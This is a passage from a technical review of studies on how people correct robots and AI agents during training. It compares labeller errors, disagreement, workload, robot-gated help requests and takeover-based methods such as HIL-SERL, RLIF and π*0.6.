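*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested whether an agent's record affects corrections as well as ratings. Sixty people from a university community each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into holes. They could push the arm to a better position whenever they liked. Without help, the robot would have failed at 48 of the 64 placements for half of the participants and at 16 for the other half. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed plan.

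They expected people to trust the good robot and miss its mistakes. The results went the other way.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% of 48 (about 5) | 2.8% of 16 (fewer than 1) |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% of 16 (fewer than 1) | 9.8% of 48 (about 5) |

Participants in both groups made between five and six errors on average, but of different kinds. People also corrected the good robot earlier than the poor one, but only when the arm's path made its target obvious early on. In those cases, they stepped in with 16% of the path still to go for the good robot, compared with 4% for the poor one. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness is less likely to explain the missed failures, because people missed more in the first half of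 the session than in the second.

A missed correction is usually worse for an agent than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary correction still shows a correct placement, but after a missed one, an agent that treats silence as approval will learn the failure as a success. By the rates in the table, about a quarter of the poor robot's placements that people left alone would have failed, compared with 1% of the good robot's. The paper gives these shares as 4% and 7%, which doesn't fit its other figures. If the table is right, silence is least reliable early in training, when the agent is poor and has the most to learn. The experiment had only ten people in each combination of robot quality and movement style, and people might have changed their standards over time with a robot that really learned.

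### Novices and experts correcting the same recordings

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind ICoPro, came closest to having many people correct the same behaviour in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. They showed 27 people four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some experience with robots or AI, and five were experienced. In each recording the robot ran into trouble, for instance by getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could step in once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The recording then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done with that correction.

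Novices stepped in earlier, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to recover. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing once the effect of the recording was removed, while the choice of recording accounted for about 31% on the same kind of measure. Expertise had a smaller effect, about 7%, on where people sent the robot. Experienced participants chose similar points and turned the robot away from the trouble, whereas some novices sent it back into the narrow tunnel.

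These choices affected the outcome. The robot explored more of the tunnels after corrections by the two more experienced groups than it did alone, but it did not do reliably better after corrections by novices. In one recording, the robot did better alone than with human help, because it made no serious mistake until near the end and few people noticed that one.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced participants at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2. A system that gave more weight to confident labellers would have favoured the least useful corrections along with the best ones. However, these ratings came from only 19 people, and the experienced group had only five members. The main analysis also treats the 108 corrections as if 108 different people had made them, which makes the differences look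 more certain than they are.

The study compares groups and does not report how often two individuals chose the same correction. Because people stepped in at different moments, they were correcting the robot in different positions. *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations* (2026) controls for this by having three people independently write down what a robot should do in the same 200 scenes. A program that compares the meaning of sentences gave their answers an average similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. But these people were not correcting anything the robot had done, and the program may score opposite instructions such as "put the cup on the left" and "put the cup on the right" as very similar. No published study appears to have asked several people to correct the same moments of an agent's training and reported how often their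 actions matched.

### When people decide to step in

Differences in timing could be random or depend on what the robot is doing. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) looked for a pattern in 3,585 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm in the same kind of shape-placing task. Only 6.5% of the corrections came before the arm had completed 70% of its path.

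Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict when people would correct the arm from seven features of its movement, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. This network did better than one that received only a measure of the path's efficiency, which researchers in this field usually assume is what people respond to. They conclude that people respond to the history of the arm's movement, not just its current position. That is plausible, but both networks received the whole sequence, so the comparison mainly shows that people respond to more than efficiency.

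The timing of a correction also helped the program predict the intended hole when its only other inputs were where the person had grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed. Timing stopped helping when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path. It also didn't help when the inputs included where the person had let go, because people usually let go right next to the hole. All of these tests used recordings, and the models pooled all 120 people, so the results don't show how much individuals differ.

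Other studies suggest that individuals have their own styles. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience each trained a robot to hang up mugs. One controlled the robot for 34.6% of the first round, and the other two for about 16%. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) sorted people who worked alongside a web-browsing agent into four groups by how often they stepped in, how late, and whether they gave control back. Their habits stayed much the same from task to task. But people also share some rules of thumb. All eight labellers in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress.

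Agreement about when to step in can be very low. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three people the same instructions and the same record of a software agent fixing a bug in 56 actions. They had to mark where someone should tell the agent to pause, reconsider or explain itself. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.05. This result comes from one record with few marks, and the measure counts two marks on neighbouring actions as a disagreement. One person had misunderstood the task at first, marking 53 of the 56 actions, and had to start again.

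In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a larger study with similar results, 22 computer science students looked for the step that had caused a software agent to fail. Pairs of students chose exactly the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. This is relevant to corrective feedback because someone who marks corrections on a recording has to find the root of a failure as well as correct it.

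Despite these low figures, people can sometimes agree closely about an agent's actions. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people judged whether each action of a computer-using agent served the user's request, and reached a kappa of 0.84. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two people deciding whether to step in reached 0.97, and some of their few disagreements were over ambiguous requests. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found both high and low agreement using the same procedure. Three people looking for the decisive error reached a kappa of 0.91 on one set of tasks, but on some long programming tasks no two of them chose the same step. People seem to agree more when they judge one action at a time against a clear rule than when they have to pick out one step in a long sequence.

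### Whether disagreement is error or information

Yu and colleagues' results are the strongest reason to treat much of the disagreement as error. People contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the clips within half an hour, which a difference in taste can't explain. So two people who disagree on a quarter of their ratings may have the same standards but apply them inconsistently. The contrast effect is also hard to treat as information when people are comparing an agent with an unrelated one. And in the tunnel study, simulations showed that some corrections worked better than others.

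People can also disagree because a task has several good solutions. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* compared 26 people's ratings in a Pac-Man game with those of a program that knew one winning strategy. The agent learned better from the people, possibly because they did not discourage other ways of winning. Judged against the program's ratings, a person who approved of one of those other ways would have been wrong.

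How a program combines corrections also matters. If one driver steers left of an obstacle and another steers right, a program that averages the two angles will drive into it. Keeping only the more popular correction avoids the obstacle but loses a good alternative. Learning both requires a policy that can represent two separate corrections, and labels that record who gave each one.

To test whether disagreement between labellers is error or information about the task, an experiment could show each labeller some of the same moments twice and then simulate the different corrections. The disagreement is information if people repeat their own choices and the alternatives work equally well. It is error if they change their minds or one correction leads to a crash. Yu and colleagues showed people repeated items for ratings, and Jiang, Sikka and colleagues simulated different corrections. The new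 experiment would need to score the simulated outcomes with something better than a rough proxy reward.

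## Experiments on how corrections are given and what they cost people

The same person can give better or worse feedback depending on how a system collects it. Researchers have compared rating with advising, demonstrating with correcting, and several ways of dividing control between a person and a robot. Most of these experiments had 10 to 20 participants, so they can detect large effects but will often miss small ones.

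### Rating an action or naming a better one

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of advice in a game called Mountain Car. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and the best rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving.

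Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part. Ten gave evaluative feedback by pressing a key to agree or disagree with the agent's last action. The other ten told the agent to go left or right on its next step. The agent always did as told, so the advice worked like an immediate correction. The researchers explained the solution to everyone beforehand. Participants had half a second per step to press a key and could stop when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they got tired of helping.

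The advice was almost twice as accurate as the ratings. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the ratings can't have been right much more than half the time, which is about what random key presses would achieve. Advisers also gave feedback on more than twice as many steps as raters did, and on almost twice the share of the steps available to them.

The accuracy gap is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in the number of steps is also statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146. That is exactly the p-value of another of their results, which suggests that they chose the threshold after seeing the data. They report no times, so their conclusion that advisers helped for longer is based on the number of steps.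 The step counts are also small. The paper gives an average of 9.15 steps with feedback across both groups, which would mean that raters averaged about six.

Bignold and colleagues think delay explains much of the accuracy gap. Suppose the agent picks among its three actions at random and only one is right. If a perfect judge's ratings always arrived one step late, and so were applied to the next action, they would be right 56% of the time, the chance that two successive actions are both right or both wrong ((1/3)² + (2/3)²). Late advice does less harm in Mountain Car, because the best action stays the same until the car changes direction. The advisers made most of their mistakes around these changes of direction.

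The size of the advantage depends on the game. If the best action changed every few steps, late advice would often be wrong too. Some systems, such as COACH, already allow for late ratings. The participants also knew the solution in advance, which removed the hardest part of advising. Another problem was that raters gave positive ratings 66% of the time on average, although the agent had barely begun to learn.

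An earlier comparison gives some support to advice. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the same people trained one agent with spoken instructions and another with Policy Shaping, Griffith and colleagues' method. They found the instructed agent less frustrating and finished training it sooner, although they gave both agents about the same amount of input.

### Demonstrating the whole task or correcting a trained agent

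In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which five drones defend an airport against an intruding drone. A person steers the defenders by clicking on a map where they should fly. In one round, participants controlled all five drones themselves for 30 to 40 games. In the next, a trained agent flew the drones and participants took over when they thought it necessary. Each round lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and participants completed the NASA Task Load Index at the end.

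Eleven people finished the study. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen score from the demonstration round is higher than one from the correction round. Higher scores mean a heavier load. The figures come from the published test statistics and count ties as half, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Scale | Chance that demonstrating scored higher |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 93% |
| Frustration | 90% |
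| Effort | 88% |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 83% |
| Temporal demand | 76% |
| Physical demand | 57% |

The demonstrating and correcting rounds involved the same clicking, and physical demand was the only workload measure that did not differ reliably between them. The design probably exaggerates the benefit of correcting, because everyone demonstrated first and so had at least half an hour of practice before they started correcting. Thirty people had agreed to take part, and those who found the work most tiring may have dropped out.

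A bigger problem is that the agents were already good. In the harder version of the game, agents trained without human help won about 80% of the time, while people controlling the drones won 64%. A participant could therefore expect to win more often by leaving such an agent alone than by flying the drones. We learn little from this about the effort of correcting a poor agent, which a labeller has to do early in training.

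The corrected games were also better training material. Islam and colleagues trained new agents with the help of 500 winning games of one of three kinds: corrected games, games played entirely by people, or games played by the trained agent alone. With corrected games, the new agents won more than 80% of the time after 1,000 training games, while agents without any recordings needed several thousand. Corrected games also worked better than the other two kinds, so the benefit did not come only from the trained agent's skill. The researchers credit variety, because the corrected games covered more of the airspace. The figure of 1,000 games does not include the training of the agent that people corrected.

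### Controlling and rating at the same time

Someone who uses a powered artificial arm may have to control it and train it at the same time. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) tested this with 13 people and a simulated robot. The robot bent and straightened its right arm in a fixed pattern, and an agent had to learn to make the left arm match. Participants tensed or relaxed one wrist along with the robot's right arm while an armband measured their muscle activity. The agent used this signal to work out where the left arm should be, but the signal did not override its actions. With the other hand, participants could give evaluative feedback by pressing keys to reward or punish the agent.

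Each person did three runs of about five minutes in random order: controlling, rating, and both together. When they did both, their ratings were sparser, and they gave noticeably fewer while the robot's arm was moving to a new position. The total number of ratings also tended to fall, but not by a statistically significant amount. Their muscle signals did not get reliably worse, although several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both jobs.

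The timing of missing ratings may matter more than their total. People were too busy to rate the agent when the target moved, which is when the agent has to react. Some people gave more than 400 ratings in a run, over one per second, while others gave far fewer. None of this affected the agents much, because the task was easy and they also had an automatic reward. Missing ratings could do more damage on a harder task where the agent depended more on people.

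### Sharing control during a takeover

A takeover avoids this conflict, since the person's control is also the feedback. But controlling a robot arm is hard, and a beginner's takeover may be clumsy even when the robot's own plan was nearly right. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, therefore let the robot keep some control. At each step of a takeover, the arm carries out a mixture of the two actions:

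$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{robot}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the person has full control, as in HG-DAgger. When it is 1, the robot acts alone. The program calculates $\alpha$ separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, because people rarely control all of these at once:

$$\alpha = f(S)\,f(C), \qquad f(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}}$$

$S$ measures how closely the person's direction matches the robot's, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). $C$ is the robot's confidence, which falls from 1 to 0 as the situation becomes less like its training data. $M$ is how hard the person pushes the controller, from 0 to 1. The table shows four worked cases.

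| Person's command | $S$ | $C$ | $M$ | Robot's share, $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push, same direction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Gentle push, same direction, unfamiliar situation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Gentle push at a right angle | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Below 0.01 |
| Hard push, same direction | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Below 0.01 |

The program averages each new value of $\alpha$ with the previous one, so control shifts over a few steps. It trains the agent on the mixed action, not on the person's command. During takeovers $\alpha$ averaged about 0.5, so the robot's own plan made up roughly half of a typical correction.

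This can weaken small corrections. If the robot is 20 degrees off course in a familiar situation and the person nudges it gently towards the right path, $S$ is 0.94 and the robot keeps about 80% of the control, so the person has to push harder to correct it.

Smith and colleagues tested the method with 14 people who had little or no experience controlling a robot arm. Each person used a real arm for one of two tasks, putting a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds into a bag. They made ten attempts with blended control and ten with full takeovers, and five of each ten used a better-trained agent. After every five attempts, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index and other questionnaires.

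The researchers report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if the methods differ than if they don't. Smith and colleagues treat a value above 3 as evidence of a difference, a value below a third as evidence of no difference, and anything in between as inconclusive. Blended control made successful attempts faster (Bayes factor 13.32) and reduced the number of steps in which people intervened (20.48). The result for workload was inconclusive (0.54), as were the results for three of the four other questionnaires. The fourth, about how smooth the corrections felt, gave evidence against a difference (0.26), although the robot's movements at the start and end of takeovers were measurably smoother.

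When two of the researchers collected corrections themselves, the Bayes factor for time was 70.8, which is strong evidence that blended control saved time but doesn't measure how much. The saving was only 5.9%, or about three and a half seconds per minute, which people may not notice.

The researchers' own corrections also produced much better agents than the novices' did. After five rounds of training on the researchers' corrections, the almond agent succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts with blended control and 3 of 20 with HG-DAgger. The cupboard agent succeeded in 14 of 20 and 8 of 20, respectively. With the novices' corrections, blended control still did better in three of four comparisons, and training on full takeovers reduced the almond agent's success rate to zero.

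Skill may not explain the whole gap between novices and researchers. On the real robot, the researchers used a virtual reality controller, while the novices used a desktop one. The researchers' corrections also accumulated over several rounds, while the novices contributed to only one round at a time.

The exact formula for $\alpha$ seems to matter less for learning than the mixing itself. In a simulated coffee-making task, agents succeeded 5% of the time after three rounds of HG-DAgger, 15% with a fixed half-and-half mixture and 27% with the full formula. But people had much less control with the fixed mixture. The arm typically took 1.15 seconds to come close to following their command, compared with 0.20 seconds with the full formula and 0.15 with HG-DAgger.

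### Who decides when to step in

Blended control still needs someone to notice the mistake. Robot-gated systems try to remove that job by having the robot decide when to ask for help. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks in unfamiliar situations, which the program detects from disagreement among five copies of the policy. It also asks in familiar situations where a separate network estimates that the robot will probably fail, such as when a ring gets wedged against a peg. The labeller sets how often the robot may ask, for example on 1% of steps, and the program chooses its thresholds to match.

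Ten people used this system and three others to supervise three simulated robot arms, each trying to place a ring over a peg. SafeDAgger hands control to the person when it predicts that its action will differ from theirs. LazyDAgger does the same but leaves the person in control for longer, to avoid repeated switching. With these robot-gated systems, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game.

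| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Steps under human control | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Seconds spent controlling | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |
| Rings placed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Mental demand and frustration | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |

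The clearest evidence about switching control between person and robot comes from comparing SafeDAgger with LazyDAgger. People controlled the robots for a similar number of steps with both, but SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often, and they found it more demanding and frustrating. Some complained that it kept asking for help in very similar situations. *LazyDAgger* (2021) had already proposed counting switches to measure burden, and reported up to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger in its own tests.

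The comparison with HG-DAgger is less fair. Its sessions lasted longer because the simulator had to render three robots at once, and participants had a different task. They also rated all four systems at the end, so they had to remember how each one felt.

Asking for help less often also means missing some failures. Hoque and colleagues ran separate training sessions on three tasks with one robot at a time. The person and robot together failed in one of 228 attempts with HG-DAgger and in 21 of 227 with ThriftyDAgger. A failure in simulation usually means that the robot ran out of time, which does little harm, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a car.

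Fewer requests also do not always mean less work. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger switched to human control 84 times, compared with 124 for HG-DAgger, but it kept the person in control for 42% of the steps instead of 17%. Its agent then succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger's, but it had more than twice as many new human steps to learn from. In a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human steps, and its agent did about as well as HG-DAgger's, with 52 successes against 56.

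In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving people the same second job in every condition. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. When it got stuck, they could mark a point on a map for it to walk to. Their second job was to check whether the robot had correctly identified objects in its camera images. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with alerts from a learned rule. People could ignore an alert or step in without one.

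The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned rule was trained on simulated missions based partly on the corrections of the 27 people in the earlier tunnel study. The program also learned to predict how much the robot would achieve alone and how much a person's help would achieve. The learned rule mostly triggers requests for help when the robot is unlikely to recover alone, and does so more often when help is likely to work.

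| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| NASA Task Load Index | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule led to reliably more exploration and a lower workload than either alternative. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how the number of alerts per session changed. Alerts that did not lead to useful help fell from about nine to four, while useful ones fell only from about eight to seven. Participants said alerts were most helpful while they were busy checking objects. Their trust in the robot did not differ reliably between conditions.

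Jiang, Paris and colleagues do not report how often the robot failed to send an alert when it was in trouble. The robot also did not train on the corrections, so they measured the benefit of help during the mission but not what an agent could learn from it. Cai and colleagues' newer robot-gated system does learn from requested help, and they report that it needs fewer takeovers than human-gated systems, but they tested it without human participants.

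Robot-gated requests seem most useful when the labeller has other work and a missed error does little harm. When an error is dangerous, someone has to keep watching, though alerts can still help that person, as they did with the walking robot.

### Speaking, pushing and moving objects

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared 12 people who answered preference questions with 12 people from an earlier study who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the arm, and overall workload was also lower for the questions. The researchers found no sign that the questions were more mentally tiring. However, the two groups were separate, and answering a preference question doesn't show the robot what to do.

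A robot might make corrections easier by explaining what it is unsure about, but the evidence is mixed. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, explanations reliably reduced the workload of answering preference questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested explanations with people guiding a robot arm that carried a mug of coffee past electronics and other people. Workload was slightly lower when the robot only showed what it planned to do, but the difference was not reliable. The researchers note that the task was easy and had no time pressure, so there was little workload to reduce.

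Speech seems to feel easier than giving exact values. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 people gave feedback on how a robot arm touched their body. They found describing the problem less mentally tiring than setting the size of the change themselves, and ten preferred it, though it was less precise. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and gave feedback in their own words or through a questionnaire. Using their own words took about two minutes longer but felt less demanding. Both studies collected preferences, not corrections of particular actions, but their findings may be relevant to relative corrections, which also leave the exact size open.

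A newer idea is to keep the robot's movement the same and move nearby objects until the movement becomes acceptable. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) made all of these edits themselves and have not yet tested how easy other people find them to make.

### Why time, counts and felt effort disagree

Each measure of workload leaves out part of the job. Hoque and colleagues define a labeller's burden as

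$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching to and from each one, and $I$ is the average number of steps the person controls per takeover. With the figures from their user study, the burden is $10.6L + 198$ for HG-DAgger and $10.0L + 220$ for LazyDAgger. Unless each switch costs more than about 36 steps, HG-DAgger has the lower burden, yet participants found it more demanding. The formula doesn't count the effort of watching for mistakes.

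Time spent controlling the robot also leaves out part of the workload. Participants spent about 260 seconds not controlling a robot in both the HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger sessions. With ThriftyDAgger they could use that time for the card game, but with HG-DAgger they had to keep watching three robots.

Some kinds of feedback can also be more tiring per minute than others. This would explain why people found using their own words easier than filling in a questionnaire, even though it took longer. Counting labels doesn't measure this difference either, since people in *Newtonian Action Advice* gave about the same amount of input to both agents but found one more frustrating.

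*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) notes that short times and low counts can reflect an early failure. If a robot drops a can after ten seconds and the attempt ends, the labeller has done very little work. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing times only for successful attempts, but this leaves out the attempts in which people may have struggled most.

Questionnaires can also mix effort with success. In the raw NASA Task Load Index, a 30-point improvement on the performance scale lowers the total by five points, even if the work was just as tiring. Jiang, Paris and colleagues report only the total, which was 12 points lower with the learned alerts than without alerts, but the robot also explored 19% more ground with them. Islam and colleagues tested each scale separately and found that people felt less mental demand and effort when correcting, as well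 as more success.

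## Logs of robots trained with human takeovers

Researchers who train real robots with takeovers usually measure human effort from the training log instead of a questionnaire. At every step, the program saves the sensor readings, the action, whether it came from the human or the policy, and any reward. Researchers use these records to calculate the training time, the success rate and the takeover rate, which is the share of steps under human control.

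The takeover rate can understate the labeller's work. Suppose a robot spends 20 seconds trying to plug in a cable. The labeller watches for 16 seconds, steers for four, and then takes 15 seconds to put the cable back for the next attempt. The takeover rate is 20%, although the labeller was busy for all 35 seconds. If the robot later succeeds without help, the rate falls to zero, but someone still has to reset the cable and probably watch the robot. A log also covers only one training run, so it leaves out the demonstrations people recorded beforehand and any earlier runs that failed.

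### HIL-SERL

Much of the later work builds on HIL-SERL or uses it as a baseline. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to teach one or two robot arms twelve skills, including pushing a memory card into a computer, assembling an IKEA shelf, threading a belt over pulleys and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.

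For most skills, a labeller first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. These examples train a classifier that gives the agent a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The labeller then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the labeller watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.

The program keeps two data stores. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the second holds every step from training. Steps from a takeover go into both stores, while the agent's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store. Suppose the robot has taken 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them under human control, and the demonstrations add another 1,000. The first store then holds 2,000 steps and the second 10,000, so training uses each takeover step six times as often as each of the agent's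 own.

HG-DAgger would train the agent to copy the human takeovers. HIL-SERL uses them to learn Q-values, so the agent can learn to do better than a clumsy correction. Because later rewards count for less, training also favors finishing quickly.

Luo, Xu and colleagues found that agents improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the agent then overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable.

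Robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 unassisted test attempts at each skill. The table shows how long training took and how well agents did when they only imitated people. The robot took ten steps per second, so the number of recorded steps divided by ten is the number of seconds it spent acting.

| Skill | Training time (hours) | Time spent acting (hours) | Success with imitation only |
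|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 1.5 | 0.9 | 29% |
| Insert solid-state drive | 1 | 0.6 | 79% |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 2.5 | 1.4 | 26% |
| Clip cable in place | 1.25 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Fit first side panel of shelf | 2 | 0.9 | 77% |
| Fit second side panel | 1.75 | 1.0 | 79% |
| Fit top panel | 1 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Fit car dashboard part | 2 | 1.0 | 41% |
| Pass object between arms | 2.5 | 1.2 | 79% |
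| Fit timing belt | 6 | 3.0 | 2% |
| Whip out Jenga block | 1.25 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Flip object in pan | 1 | 0.7 | 46% |

HIL-SERL agents were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. Takeovers became shorter during training, and the takeover rate, averaged over the latest 20 attempts, fell to zero by the end.

Takeovers made a large difference for some skills and none for others. Without them, even an agent that started with 200 demonstrations succeeded in only 48% of attempts at the memory card task and none at the dashboard task, though it flipped the object every time. The Jenga agent also learned without takeovers, because a person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-swing.

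The log shows that the takeover rate leaves out a lot of human work. Training the twelve skills took 23.75 hours, but the robots were acting for only about 12 of those hours. The rest presumably went on resets, pauses and computation. People reset the scene by hand for at least five of the skills. Training on the timing belt took 108,000 steps, and each attempt was limited to 200, so somebody must have put the belt back at least 540 times.

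For ten of the skills, the imitation agents used HG-DAgger, with the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and roughly as many takeovers per attempt. They averaged 54%. Their takeover rate did not consistently fall, so they probably received at least as much human time as HIL-SERL. For the other two skills, HIL-SERL was compared with plain behaviour cloning, trained on 50 demonstrations for the Jenga block and 200 for the pan.

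Two of the four researchers, Charles Xu and Jeffrey Wu, ran many of the experiments, so the labellers had probably built the system and knew which method they were training. Their results may be a poor guide to how a factory worker would do with the same mouse.

### Learning from the decision to step in

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from some of the researchers behind HIL-SERL, does without the classifier that HIL-SERL needs to recognise success. It gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so the agent learns to avoid whatever makes people intervene.

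If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an agent that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while an RLIF agent learns to assign a low value to the situation that led to the braking. With a discount of 0.99, a decision that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a Q-value of about −0.9, so the agent will prefer an earlier decision that avoids the danger.

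The correction can therefore be poor, as long as the labeller tends to step in when the agent is doing badly. This is useful because people often notice mistakes they can't fix well. In *Q-OIL*, for example, some people's corrections were barely more likely than not to improve on the robot's action. Luo, Dong and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, and that its lead was larger with worse labellers. Much of this testing used scripted labellers in simulation, although the team also trained a real robot with a human labeller.

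RLIF's weakness is that it counts a lack of intervention as approval. If the labeller looks away for five minutes, the agent gets a perfect score for that time. People in the shape-placing experiment missed some failures and needlessly corrected some successes, and RLIF would have trained the agent on both kinds of mistake.

Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), also learns from when a person intervenes, but only through imitation. A person supervises the robot as it works and takes over when something goes wrong. The system then trains on the resulting data by behaviour cloning, weighting each step according to whether a person intervened. The main result was that a robot could work reliably with a person's help while its policy improved. The researchers left the strain of constant watching to future work.

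A fall in the takeover rate is hard to interpret without the starting rate. In *ARMADA* (2025), the rate fell by 8.8 percentage points over three rounds with Sirius and by 23.3 points with ARMADA, which detects failures automatically. But ARMADA started with a higher rate, because its way of rewinding the robot required more human control at first. If ARMADA had started at 45% and Sirius at 25% (invented figures), ARMADA would still have ended with the higher rate, at about 22% against 16%.

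### Corrections for a large pretrained model

HIL-SERL trains a separate small network for each skill. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) instead started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their company, Physical Intelligence, had already trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many kinds of robot. They then improved it on tasks such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes.

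The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert labeller watches and takes over when necessary. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the program uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of what the robot did. Suppose the network predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. That is 20 fewer than the expected 250, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 270, the advantage is −20.

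The program labels each action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "negative" otherwise. It trains the large model on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot later works alone, the program always sets the label to "positive".

The program labels every correction positive without applying this test, so even a takeover that put the robot 20 steps behind counts as a good example. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. But they also say that takeovers are disruptive, that even experts can't correct with consistent quality, and that corrections do little to improve subtler things such as speed. In their system, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the agent solutions it would struggle to find, while the agent learns the details from its own attempts.

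In espresso making and in folding varied laundry, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The final agent folded and labelled boxes correctly within the time limit about 90% of the time.

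How much of this came from corrections is unclear. The agent that folded T-shirts and shorts improved without any, succeeding more than 90% of the time after one round. In a stricter test, where the collar had to end up facing upwards, an agent reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections. Box assembly used takeovers, but the main comparison doesn't separate their effect from the effect of the robot's own practice.

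The number of attempts is also only a rough measure of the workload. The tasks in the study take 5 to 15 minutes, so even at five minutes each, 360 supervised attempts would mean 30 hours of watching per round. Amin and colleagues note that people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

### Allowing for imperfect corrections

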